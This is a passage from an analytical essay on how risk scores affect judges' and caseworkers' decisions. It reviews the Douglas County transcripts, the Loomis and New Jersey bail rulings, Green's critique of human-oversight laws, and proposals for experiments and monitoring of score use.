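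A tool cannot change how a judge weighs risk if the judge never reads it. But the Pennsylvania result is weak evidence about the PSA, because PSA users see scores and often a recommendation on release. One Pennsylvania judge described weighing the tool's advice against a person's liberty. The tool had suggested ordering a background report, which can take 60 days or more, and the judge refused to keep someone in jail for another eight weeks on a computer program's suggestion.

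### Caseworkers who reason aloud

In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses verbatim transcripts of 41 of these meetings, which covered 207 reports. The meetings were recorded during a randomised trial in which only some teams could see a risk score.

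The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. It drew on 460 facts from past records but nothing from the new report. A team first reviewed the family's history, then read the report and discussed what to do. The team opened the score only after reaching an initial view, and could then change its decision. Each report took about 12 minutes on average.

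These transcripts are the closest thing to a direct record of how officials weigh a score. The caseworkers were explaining their reasoning to colleagues before the decision was final, whereas judges in interviews have to reconstruct their reasoning afterwards for a stranger. Researchers could also compare what the same people said about the same family before and after seeing the score.

The caseworkers accepted the score when it matched their view, and Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned such a score. When the score differed from their view, the caseworkers looked for faults in the tool. They suggested that it gave too much weight to old records or to a parent's drinking, or that it missed important context. One team closed a case despite a score of 19 because the authorities had already investigated the earlier concerns.

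Some of these objections were sound, because the tool did leave out the new allegation. But people who check a score for errors only when they disagree with it will rarely discover that their own judgment was wrong, or right for the wrong reasons.

The caseworkers also disregarded scores in the middle of the range. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". Another team, unsure whether to investigate a family, took a score of 8 to mean that the tool was unsure too. In fact, any score below 9 meant a less than 5% chance of removal from home, and even a score of 20 meant only a 35% chance. The screen displayed these percentages, but the teams discussed only the score. Under the threshold model, each team would choose a percentage above which it would investigate, but none did.

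Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision, both towards investigation. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial information. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker reconsidered some cuts on the child that might have come from scratching. In the other, the team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker felt uncomfortable with that decision and asked the colleagues on the open case to combine it with the report.

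Either change could reflect a higher estimate of risk. But in the first case the evidence about the cuts had not changed, and the caseworker may have become less willing to give the family the benefit of the doubt. The discomfort in the second case could come from new information or from fear of a terrible mistake. Even a verbatim record is not enough to tell which explanation is right unless the person says how likely they think the harm is, both before and after seeing the score.

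The full trial's results point in the same direction as these two changes. Eiermann and colleagues report that caseworkers who had the scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases, but there was no matching change for low-risk ones. They suggest that the caseworkers may have worried more about missing a child in danger.

Their own statistical test adds little. They found no significant link between scores and decisions, but the estimate was imprecise. By a rough calculation, the odds of investigation at a score of 20 could have been anywhere from about a sixth to three times the odds at a score of 1. Even a strong link would not have shown that the scores influenced the caseworkers, because the caseworkers and the tool both relied on the family's history.

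The result also comes from one county, soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them. The caseworkers saw the score only after forming a view, whereas a judge who sees a score at the top of a file might look for facts that fit it.

### A transcript study for bail

Esthappan recommends analysing courtroom transcripts to measure how scores are linked to judges' decisions. Ordinary transcripts would show how often judges cite a score, but a judge in open court is also speaking to the victim, the press and perhaps a higher court. A transcript of Judge Hall's explanation to a victim would read the same whether or not the score had changed his mind.

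An equivalent of the Douglas County study would need judges to reason aloud in private. The judge would read the papers, record a provisional decision with reasons, then look at the score and record a final decision. In a random half of cases, the judge would reconsider the papers without a score, because people sometimes change their minds on a second look. Utah's judges, who decide alone and on paper, could do this more easily than judges in a crowded courtroom. Courts would first have to decide whether lawyers could obtain the recordings for an appeal.

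Researchers could then count how often judges mentioned new arrests, missed court dates, and defendants' jobs and children. If a score draws attention to risk, judges who see one should talk less about what jail would do to the defendant. But judges could talk more about risk without giving it more weight, because the score gives them something new to discuss. Researchers would therefore also have to ask judges to estimate the risk before and after seeing the score. They would ask only in a random sample of cases, because the question itself can draw attention to risk.

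Such a study would have to be large. If judges mentioned the harm of jail in 40% of cases without a score and 30% with one, researchers would need about 350 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if judges differed a lot from one another.

It would also have to record what the lawyers say. For *Risk Roulette*, Robson (2024) observed pretrial hearings and interviewed prosecutors and defence lawyers. She argues that research on judges' personal attitudes to risk scores leaves out the laws and procedures that determine how a judge can use a score.

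### How far to trust the reasons people give

People often describe their own reasoning wrongly. Nine of the judges Pruss interviewed said that judges dislike being told what to do, but none of the nine thought this applied to them. Seven thought their own sentencing was better than other judges'. Participants in Green and Chen's experiment did not seem to notice any change in how they weighed risk, and judges might not notice one either.

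Few elected judges would want to admit that they let a computer decide, so a judge's claim to have ignored a score is weak evidence that the score had no effect. Judge Hall's admission is more credible because it does not flatter him, but it cannot show how common the practice is.

The judges who agree to an interview may also be unusual. Pruss approached 86 judges and interviewed 17% of them, some on the recommendation of earlier participants. She thinks her sample probably knew more about risk assessments than most judges, and some of those who declined said it was because they were unfamiliar with the tool. More judges may therefore have disregarded the tool than the interviews suggest. The sentencing commission's figures support her main finding, since judges did not order more background reports after the tool was introduced.

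Esthappan's study reached a larger share of the judges, but the direction of any bias in it is harder to guess. Judges who dislike the tool might have welcomed a chance to complain, and those who rely on it heavily might have preferred not to discuss it.

### Widespread disregard and undue influence

Pruss criticizes many studies for assuming, without evidence, that officials follow predictive tools uncritically. The interviews and transcripts are evidence against that assumption, but much weaker evidence against the narrower worry that a score changes how judges weigh risk when they use it.

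Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants and pays attention only to the 100 highest risk scores. She would detain 50 of those 100 people without the scores, but detains 65 with them. She can truthfully say that scores almost never change her decisions, since 985 of the 1,000 stay the same. The overall detention rate rises by only 1.5 percentage points, but the rate for people with the highest scores rises by 15. The scores have either made her think those people are riskier or changed how much risk she will accept.

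A risk score can also influence a judge who thinks it is worthless. The judge may still set higher bail for someone labelled high risk, for fear of how a newspaper would describe the release. The score would then affect the decision without giving the judge better information about the defendant.

Interviewing only judges would also miss any influence a score has through the prosecutor's bail request. But if nobody in the courtroom reads the score, as seems to have been common with Pennsylvania's sentencing tool, it can't unduly influence the decision.

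## Laws that rely on the judge's final say

Courts and legislatures usually allow risk scores on the condition that a judge makes the final decision. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin approved scores for sentencing on that basis, New Jersey applies the same idea to bail, and the European Union requires human oversight of many AI systems. This condition lets a judge reject a wrong score, but it gives much less protection when a correct score changes how heavily the judge weighs risk.

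### Indiana's rule for sentencing

Anthony Malenchik, aged 20, pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted that he was a habitual offender. The probation department scored him 41 on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), which put him in the high-risk category. The LSI-R covers work, family and friends as well as criminal record, and some of the answers depend on the probation officer's opinion. The judge mentioned the score twice and sentenced Malenchik to six years, two of them suspended.

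In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court unanimously upheld Malenchik's sentence. Justice Dickson wrote that risk assessment tools "do not replace but may inform" a judge's decision. Judges could not treat a score as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance or use it to determine the length of a sentence, but they could use it to help decide whether to suspend the sentence or how to design probation. The court otherwise left the proper weight of scores to the "sound discernment and discretion of trial judges."

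It was unclear how Malenchik's judge had used the score because the transcript lacked punctuation at a crucial point. Dickson noted that the judge might have been citing the LSI-R as evidence of a high risk of reoffending or for the steps that should follow, such as treatment. The justices did not need to settle this, because the judge had given other reasons for the sentence, including that Malenchik had a criminal record and was on probation at the time of the offence.

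### Loomis and its five warnings

The best-known ruling on risk scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker keeps its formula secret, rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report containing the scores included a warning that they were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. The judge still cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to 11 years, six of them in confinement.

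Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote for the court that considering COMPAS does not violate due process "if used properly". Judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severely to sentence them. A score also cannot be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether a person can safely and effectively serve the sentence in the community. Judges must explain which other factors "independently support the sentence imposed". Yet Bradley allowed them to use scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, which seems hard to do without letting the score affect whether someone goes to prison.

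Any presentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment must list the limits on its use and give judges five warnings:

- The tool's maker has refused to disclose how it weighs factors or calculates scores, on the ground that this information is proprietary.
- The scores rely on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the tool classifies a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high risk.
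- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
- The developers designed COMPAS for decisions by the Department of Corrections on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Most of these warnings help a judge decide how far to trust a score. The last comes closest to dealing with how judges weigh risk against other considerations, because sentencing has aims, such as punishment, that COMPAS does not address. But none of them covers the possibility that seeing a score may change how much importance judges attach to risk.

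The justices upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge said at a later hearing that it "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. The judge may well have been right, but people cannot always tell what has influenced them, and Green and Chen's participants apparently could not.

In separate opinions, two justices discussed how judges should use COMPAS. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" it but may not "rely" on it. She used dictionary definitions to explain the difference, but it is harder to apply when a judge weighs the score, the crime and the person's record together. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record the strengths, weaknesses and relevance of any tool they considered. She added that the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers, yet had refused a brief from the company that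 made it.

### New Jersey's rule on departures

Both of those cases were about sentencing, but New Jersey has rules on scores in bail decisions. Its bail law, in force since January 2017, requires courts to consider a risk assessment, and they use the PSA. New Jersey's statutes (2021) provide that if a judge's order on release is "contrary to a recommendation made in a risk assessment", the judge "shall provide an explanation" in the release document. In *State v. Baker* (2017), the New Jersey Supreme Court sent a case back because the trial judge had not given written reasons for departing from a recommendation to detain.

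New Jersey's *Contents of pretrial detention order; temporary release* (2023) also requires written findings of fact and a statement of reasons for every detention order, even if the judge is following a recommendation. The departure rule therefore matters most when a judge releases someone. Under that rule, a judge who drops a recommended condition, such as monthly check-ins, must explain why, but a judge who accepts it does not. This is a small burden, but it gives a busy judge one more reason to follow the recommendation. It also means that judges record their reasoning under the rule only when they disagree with the recommendation, although a score can influence decisions that match it too.

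New Jersey's justices have also limited how much weight judges can give a recommendation. Prosecutors had charged Hassan Travis with first-degree robbery. His PSA scores for missing court and for a new arrest were both 1 out of 6, the lowest possible, but the decision-making framework (DMF) recommended against release because of the charge. A court rule allowed judges to treat such a recommendation as enough evidence to order detention, and the judge who detained Travis listed it among the reasons.

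The New Jersey Supreme Court changed that rule in *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), which also covered Travis's appeal. A recommendation based only on the type of charge can no longer justify detention by itself, unless the charge is murder or a crime that carries a life sentence. Without the change, a judge could have taken the recommendation as evidence that Travis was dangerous, when it was based only on the charge against him.

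The legislature has since set some recommendations itself. According to the New Jersey Courts' *Directive #08-22*, pretrial staff must now recommend against release for certain gun charges. Legislators are entitled to be strict on gun crime, but a judge who receives their policy as a risk tool's recommendation may mistake it for a prediction.

### Human oversight in Europe and Virginia

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems for human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output and to stay aware of automation bias.

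The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. It also includes systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk that someone will offend or reoffend. A bail score for judges probably belongs under one of these headings, but neither fits exactly. A fixed table of points like the PSA might not count as an AI system under the Act. Courts have time to work this out, because an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

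Article 14 mentions automation bias and so addresses the overseer's own thinking, which the Loomis warnings mostly do not. But a judge can avoid automation bias and still weigh risk differently after seeing a score. For example, a judge who rightly discounts an inflated score may still become less willing to accept the remaining risk.

In 2025 Virginia enacted House Bill 1642, which requires a human to make decisions on pretrial release, sentencing and parole. It also allows people to challenge an AI tool's recommendation or prediction wherever the law already permits an objection. Virginia's judges were already making these decisions themselves, so the law mainly prevents AI tools from replacing them in the future.

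### Green's survey of oversight policies

Ben Green, who ran the 2021 experiment with Yiling Chen, later examined whether people can do what such laws expect of them. For *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022), he collected 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance, court rulings and manuals for risk tools, and sorted them by the kind of oversight they call for.

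| Kind of oversight | Documents | Example | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | The EU's data protection law | Advisory tools are not covered, and a token human role is enough to avoid the limits |
| Emphasis on human discretion | 14 | *Malenchik* and *Loomis* | People often follow bad advice and reject good advice |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | The policies do not define "meaningful", and the usual remedies work poorly |

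Policymakers generally consider human input "meaningful" when officials can disagree with a tool, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. Green argues that judges can already disagree, but often do so in ways that make decisions worse. In some studies, explanations of a tool's output led people to trust it more even when it was wrong. Automation bias has also persisted after training and explicit instructions to check a system's work.

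Green thinks staff miss a tool's mistakes partly because the task itself is difficult. Agencies adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to correct it. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

Green also objects that oversight policies make weak tools look safe and shift the blame for failures onto junior staff. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, though he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the people who chose to buy and use the system more responsible than the officers who trusted it.

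Green finds a contradiction in *Loomis* too. The justices praised risk assessments for giving judges better information, but approved the one in this case because it had made no difference to the sentence. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to provide one if it isn't allowed to change any.

Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too sweeping. Staff at the Allegheny County hotline departed from wrong scores more often than from correct ones, as he acknowledges, and a minority of bail judges have improved on an algorithm. He also cites Starr's experiment with law students and Skeem and colleagues' experiment with judges as signs that scores make people give risk more weight. Neither experiment could establish this, as Green and Chen had written a year earlier.

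### Evidence before a tool is used

Green proposes that before using a tool, an agency should have to explain in writing why it suits the decision. He would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition. For others, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual judgment and whether open, rigorous tests have shown the tool to be accurate and fair. Bail decisions need a lot of individual judgment, so under his proposal judges would not receive an untrustworthy score at all, and would receive a trustworthy one only if research showed that it improved their decisions.

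The agency would then have to show that people can use the tool well. Green suggests experiments first with lay people and then with the officials who would use the tool, and monitoring after adoption. None of the policies he reviewed required agencies to test how well people work with a tool before putting it into use.

Finally, the agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Green's local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the US procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments and responds to them.

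The proposal assigns the burden of proof sensibly, but a test of whether a tool "improves" decisions could still miss a change in how people weigh risk. Green mentions accuracy and fairness as common measures of improvement. In his bail simulation with Chen, a change in how participants weighed risk made decisions more accurate, so it would have counted as a benefit in a test of accuracy alone. To detect such a change, an agency would also need to measure perceived risk.

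Experiments cannot determine how many needless detentions are worth one prevented crime, but a DMF has to reflect some answer. Public review could help by letting a council debate that answer before judges receive it as a recommendation. An unforeseen change in judges' reasoning would be harder to debate.

### What the right to override leaves out

Jonathan Mercedes's case illustrates how a judge's right to override helps when a score contains a mistake. Police arrested him on a warrant over a shooting, and he then also faced heroin charges. His PSA for the heroin case counted the shooting charges as pending, and his new-arrest score was 6, compared with 4 in the shooting case. The trial judge concluded that the shooting charges did not meet the tool's definition of "pending", and the New Jersey Supreme Court agreed, according to its clerk's summary.

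When a score changes how a judge weighs risk, there is no such error for the judge to catch. Suppose a correct score lowers both the judge's estimate of risk and the threshold for detention, as in the earlier example where the defendant still went to jail. The judge checks the score, finds no error and detains the defendant. The right to override the score doesn't help here because the judge doesn't disagree with it.

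Written reasons may not show the change either. The judge can honestly cite the charge, the criminal record and the danger to the public, all of which would have been in the file without a score. An appeal court can check that these reasons are lawful, but it usually cannot tell whether they would have been enough for the same judge a year earlier.

The test in *Loomis*, whether other factors support the sentence, is easy to pass when the law allows a wide range of outcomes. Loomis faced a maximum of 17 years and six months, and his lawyer accepted that he would not have challenged the 11-year sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. If the score had added a year by making the judge more cautious, the other factors could still have supported the result. In Wisconsin, a defendant must also prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor, which would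 be very difficult if the judge was unaware of the score's influence.

### The case for existing safeguards

The strongest reason not to change the law is that scores may have too little influence to justify more regulation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only modest effects on judges' decisions, and judges override many recommendations. A requirement for costly experiments could keep useful information from judges, and nobody has yet measured in court the harm it is meant to prevent.

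Judges who don't use risk scores also weigh risk in ways that others can't see. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a defendant's demeanour or the judge's own fatigue can affect judgment but reveal little about risk. The Wisconsin justices quoted their earlier warning about conclusions that "seem to be intuitively correct at the moment". Green would keep decisions entirely human unless evidence supported adding a tool, but unaided judges have never had to meet a similar standard of evidence. The PSA's weights are at least public, and a defence lawyer can dispute them.

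Appeals can also correct how judges weigh facts. In Mercedes, the New Jersey justices were concerned that the trial judge had given little weight to nine missed court dates, and they sent the case back. Prosecutors can appeal too. In 2017 the New Jersey Appellate Division heard the state's appeal after a judge refused to detain a defendant whose juvenile record did not count towards the risk scores.

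These are good reasons not to treat unaided judgment as a neutral standard. They are less convincing as a defence of relying on appeals, because appeal courts review one case at a time. If scores made judges more cautious and raised detention from 25% to 30% of 1,000 defendants, 50 more people would be in jail. Each of the 300 detention orders might contain lawful reasons, and no appeal court could identify the 50 that resulted from the change. Only someone who compared the totals would see the increase.

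## Ways to present and supervise advisory scores

A court that keeps using risk scores can change how it shows them to judges and check what judges do with them. In experiments with lay people, asking participants for their own estimate before showing them the score improved their predictions a little, while explanations, feedback and warnings mostly didn't help. Most of these experiments measured accuracy, so we learn little from them about how much weight people give to risk. Regular checks on judges' decisions could tell us more, but every check has drawbacks and would miss something.

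### An estimate before the score

In March 2019, Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested different ways of showing a score. They recruited 1,156 people on Mechanical Turk for a bail task and 732 for a loan task. Each participant estimated the risk in 40 cases. Some saw no score and some saw a plain percentage. The other participants saw the percentage with one of four changes:

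- The answer form already had the score selected, although participants could change it. Some courts do something similar by treating the score as the default and asking judges to justify departures.
- Participants gave their own estimate, then saw the score and answered again.
- A short explanation listed the facts that had raised or lowered the score.
- After each answer, participants learned what the person had actually done.

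The table gives average accuracy on the scale from Green and Chen's other experiments, where 1 is perfect. The gain is how far a condition moved people's accuracy from its unaided level (0) towards the accuracy of the score alone (1).

| Condition | Bail: accuracy | Bail: gain | Loans: accuracy | Loans: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0 | 0.757 | 0 |
| Plain score | 0.774 | 0.464 | 0.802 | 0.682 |
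| Own estimate first, then score | 0.782 | 0.603 | 0.813 | 0.821 |
| Score, with feedback after each case | 0.751 | 0.011 | 0.779 | 0.327 |
| Score alone, without a person | 0.803 | 1 | 0.823 | 1 |

Explanations and the preselected answer made no significant difference compared with the plain score. Giving an estimate first produced the best results in both tasks, but the improvement was modest. In the bail task, someone who answered 30% for every defendant would have done about as well.

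Participants who got feedback did worse than those who saw only the score. The feedback reported each outcome as a yes or no, and after the first case many participants began to answer as if they should be certain. In the bail task, the share of 0% answers rose by a factor of 1.8. Judges who hear about individual arrests get much the same kind of feedback, and only about people who were out of jail. It would probably be more useful to tell judges how many of every 100 people with a given score missed court.

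Participants who estimated first also did better even before they saw a case's score. Their first answers in the bail task averaged 0.772, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw scores, so about two-thirds of their improvement came before the score appeared. Green and Chen think scores in earlier cases had trained them. This is evidence, though only from lay people, of the spillover that the analyses of the Dane County and Utah trials assume did not happen.

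Estimating first also seemed to reduce racial differences in how people used the score. When the plain score was higher than the unaided estimate, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants, a gap of 0.38. The gap was only 0.07 among people who estimated first, but Green and Chen measured the score's influence on them from each person's own first answer, which leaves out any bias in that answer. Comparing final answers with the score avoids this problem. Participants shown the plain score departed from it in a harsher direction for Black defendants than for white ones, by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The difference was 0.6 points among those who estimated first.

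The participants in the experiment did not make bail decisions. Asking a judge for a percentage first might improve the estimate but draw even more attention to risk. A court could instead ask the judge to make a provisional decision before opening the score, as the child-welfare teams in Douglas County do. That would also leave a record of which decisions changed after the judge saw the score.

### Warnings and wording

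In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required written warnings about the limits of a risk score. Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested these warnings in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (2021), using 50 past cases and 878 lay Americans with jury experience. According to Max Planck Law's summary, the warnings changed participants' estimates of reoffending and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also became no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend.

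This experiment is more informative about judges' reasoning than most tests of how scores are presented because it recorded both risk estimates and decisions. The simplest explanation for the result is that few estimates changed enough to alter a participant's decision. Participants might also have given risk a different weight after reading the warnings, offsetting the change in their estimates. Either way, a warning gives defendants little protection if it changes estimates of their risk without changing decisions.

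Plainer language made little difference, and neither did telling participants how inaccurate the predictions were. Stronger graphical warnings, combined with feedback and pay for correct answers, made people follow the advice less, but they mostly rejected it when it was closer to the truth. This is a reason to doubt that a court can fix a problem with scores by adding a paragraph to the report, although the participants were not judges and decided on bail, whereas *Loomis* concerned sentencing.

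Warnings may help more with other problems. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, report that warning people about this risk reduced how much they acquired an AI system's bias. For a judge, picking up a tool's bias is a different mistake from giving an accurate estimate too much weight.

Researchers could test more directly how people weigh risk by showing one group "30% chance of missing court" and another "70% chance of attending", then comparing how many defendants each group detains. If both phrases produce the same estimates of risk, any difference in detention must come from how people weigh that risk. The estimates should come from separate groups, as in the 2021 experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in detention from 45% to 40%, researchers would need about 1,500 independent decisions under each wording. That is feasible online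 but would take some time even in a busy court.

A third version of the sheet could add an estimate of how likely the defendant is to lose a job or home if detained. If judges give risk too much weight because it is the only factor with a number, a number for the harm of detention might correct that. But it might also lead them to neglect harms that nobody has measured.

### Triage scores

A risk score doesn't estimate what difference bail or monitoring would make, however a court displays it. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores", which estimate what would happen under each possible decision. If the choice is between release on recognizance (ROR) and cash bail, defendants fall into four types. "Safe" defendants would have no new arrest under either decision, and "hopeless" ones would have one under both. "Preventable" defendants would have a new arrest only on ROR. "Backlash" defendants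 would have one only with cash bail, perhaps because they lost a job after a few days in jail.

Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of a new arrest if released on their own recognizance, so they have the same risk score. Cash bail would reduce the chance to 10% for defendant A but only to 35% for defendant B. Suppose also that a new arrest counts as 100 units of harm and cash bail counts as 20, which covers the harm to the defendant and the expense to the public.

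| | Defendant A | Defendant B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of new arrest on ROR | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of new arrest with cash bail | 10% | 35% |
| Expected cost of ROR | 40 | 40 |
| Expected cost of cash bail | 20 + 10 = 30 | 20 + 35 = 55 |
| Less costly decision | Cash bail | ROR |

On these values, a court should set cash bail only when

(risk on ROR − risk with cash bail) × cost of a new arrest > cost of cash bail.

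The earlier threshold rule is a special case in which jail prevents all misconduct. In Dane County, where stricter decisions seemed to prevent little misconduct, most defendants would resemble B more than A.

Imai and colleagues also allow for regret about what would have happened under the other decision. Suppose the court adds a loss of 30 whenever it sets cash bail for someone who would have had no new arrest on ROR. There is a 60% chance that defendant A is such a person, so the expected loss from cash bail rises by 18, from 30 to 48. ROR then becomes the better choice for A too, although the predictions have not changed.

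If a judge can choose only between release on recognizance (ROR) and cash bail, a court could get the same answer without a separate figure for regret by assigning a loss of 50 to cash bail and 130 to a new arrest after ROR. A separate figure is more useful when the judge can choose between ROR, low bail, high bail and remand, because ordinary losses cannot then express every pattern of regret.

Imai and colleagues leave the choice of the 100, the 20 and the 30 to decision-makers, and say that any real use would require careful work to find out what those decision-makers value. When they used the Utah data to find the best simple rule for setting bail, the rule changed substantially with the values chosen. For example, a conventional risk score ignores missed court dates that happen despite cash bail. When the researchers counted these as a harm and included a little regret, the best rule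 set cash bail for substantially fewer defendants.

The predictions are also harder to make than those in an ordinary risk score. No defendant receives both ROR and cash bail for the same arrest, so researchers must compare defendants who received different decisions and assume they have accounted for everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. That assumption is plausible in Utah, where Imai and colleagues had all the papers the judges saw, including the police statements. It would be much less plausible where judges hear from lawyers and see the defendant. Imai and colleagues present a framework for evaluating decisions, not a triage score that a judge could use.

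If a court built such a tool, it would still have to decide how much to show the judge. A bare recommendation for cash bail would hide the value judgments behind it, as recommendations from a decision-making framework (DMF) often do now. Showing only the chances of a new arrest with and without cash bail would leave the weighing to the judge, and might remind the judge that bail sometimes achieves very little. The public could at least debate a published table of costs, although many people would find it distasteful to put a number on someone's liberty.

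### Tests before judges use a tool

Evidence on how officials use a tool usually comes from records of systems that have been running for years. Green and Chen point out that by the time anyone finds a problem in such records, the tool will already have affected many people. That is a strong reason to test tools in two stages, as Green proposes, first with lay people and then with officials.

The first stage is cheap. Green and Chen's 2021 experiment paid its 2,140 participants less than $7,000 in total, not counting the website's fees or the researchers' time. A similar test could reveal a confusing display, double counting of a criminal record, or a large shift in how people weigh risk. Participants should also estimate the risk in a few extra cases at the end. The agency should say beforehand how large a change in detention, at the same estimated risk, would stop it from adopting the tool,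 because otherwise it could explain away almost any result.

A reassuring result from tests with lay people isn't enough to approve a tool. The second stage tests it with judges, who have training and professional habits that lay people lack. But judges are busy and hard to recruit, and simulated cases still leave out the fear of blame.

The comparison should include other ways of helping judges. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that introducing a predictive tool amounts to a policy change, and that agencies should evaluate it by its effects on decisions and outcomes. They also say agencies should count the full cost of running a tool, including staff and data, and ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere. For bail, a test could compare a score with a plain list of past convictions, or with spending the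 same money on court date reminders.

### Randomising judges instead of cases

Once a tool is in use, a trial that hides the score in some of a judge's cases can miss changes that affect all of that judge's decisions. Raji and Liu describe a two-level design that economists use for similar problems. A bail trial with this design might assign a third of judges to see no scores, a third to see them in half of their cases, and a third to see them in every case.

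Comparing the first two groups would reveal such changes, and comparing the last two would show whether judges follow advice more readily when they always see it.

Raji and Liu say that researchers have not yet widely used such designs to study how people work with algorithms, with some exceptions in healthcare. Neither the Dane County trial nor the Utah trial used one.

The main difficulty is finding enough judges. If their usual rates of cash bail have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a comparison of two equal groups needs about 100 judges in total for a margin of error of 4 points. If judges' earlier and later rates have a correlation of 0.8, about 35 judges would be enough. Few counties have that many bail judges, so a state would probably have to organise the trial. It could introduce the tool in different courts in a random order, which would allow a comparison without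 permanently denying anyone the score.

Judges might still discuss the scores with colleagues in the other group. Randomising whole courts would reduce that problem but leave fewer units to compare. The trial would still need estimates of how risky judges perceived defendants to be, to show why decisions had changed.

### Tracking how detention rises with risk

Few courts can run an experiment every year, but many could publish how often judges detain people at each score. If they used archived records to calculate scores for old cases, they could also compare current decisions with those made before judges had the tool. Suppose detention falls from 10% to 8% among people with low scores and rises from 45% to 57% among those with high scores. The overall rate might hardly change, as in Dane County, but the breakdown would show that detention now rises more steeply with the score.

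After a court adopts a risk score, detention rates could rise more steeply with the score even if judges weigh risk as they did before. Judges previously estimated risk without the score, so their decisions would have followed it less closely. To track how judges weigh risk, a court could ask them to estimate the defendant's risk as a percentage after a random 5% of decisions, then compare detention rates at the same perceived risk from year to year.

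A court with 10,000 decisions a year would collect 500 estimates. If it divided these into five equal groups by level of risk, it could calculate a detention rate for each group with a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points. Results for each racial group would be even less precise, so the court would need to combine several years of data or share data with other courts. A judge who has just sent someone to jail may also give a high estimate to justify the decision. The court could check for this by asking a second judge to estimate the risk from the same file without knowing the first judge's decision.

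Courts should report racial gaps in detention both overall and among people with the same perceived risk. The overall gap can widen just because detention rises more steeply with risk. A gap among people with the same perceived risk would point to a different problem, such as judges accepting less risk from Black defendants.

Agencies check whether scores predict what they are supposed to. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) cites a 2025 validation of a release assessment published by the New York City Criminal Justice Agency. Validation is necessary but not sufficient, because the score could remain just as accurate while judges became much less willing to accept risk.

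Changes in the jail population are also a poor substitute for tracking how judges decide. Liu and colleagues cite a 67% fall in pretrial detention after New Jersey introduced its algorithmic assessment, but they warn that the effects of such tools are hard to separate from those of wider reforms. New Jersey changed its bail law at the same time.

### Reasons and overrides

A court could also require judges to write down the reasons for release that have nothing to do with the score. On a form, judges might describe what detention would do to the defendant's job, home and children, and list the milder conditions they considered. Their answers could reveal that a judge had stopped thinking about the defendant's liberty, and writing them might prompt the judge to think about it again. Where the law allows judges to consider only facts relevant to misconduct, the form would have to leave out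 some of these topics.

New Jersey already requires written reasons for detention orders and for departures from a recommendation, but not this list. If a form took one minute, 10,000 cases a year would take judges about 167 hours. That is manageable, but judges under pressure may resort to stock phrases, such as "flight risk", which Kentucky accepted as an explanation. A judge may also fill in the form after deciding on other grounds. The state could test whether the form changes decisions by introducing it first in randomly chosen courts.

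Reviewing overrides would help a court find wrong scores and judges who depart from advice for poor reasons. Reviewers need to examine overrides in both directions and account for the selective labels problem, which arises because courts can observe new arrests only among the people they release. Suppose judges release 100 people against a recommendation to detain, and 30 of them are arrested again. Judges also detain 100 people against a recommendation to release, 70 of whom would not have been arrested again. A reviewer who counts only new arrests will find 30 mistakes by the lenient judges and none by the strict ones. If the court then tells judges to be more careful, it will increase unnecessary detention, which was already the larger problem.

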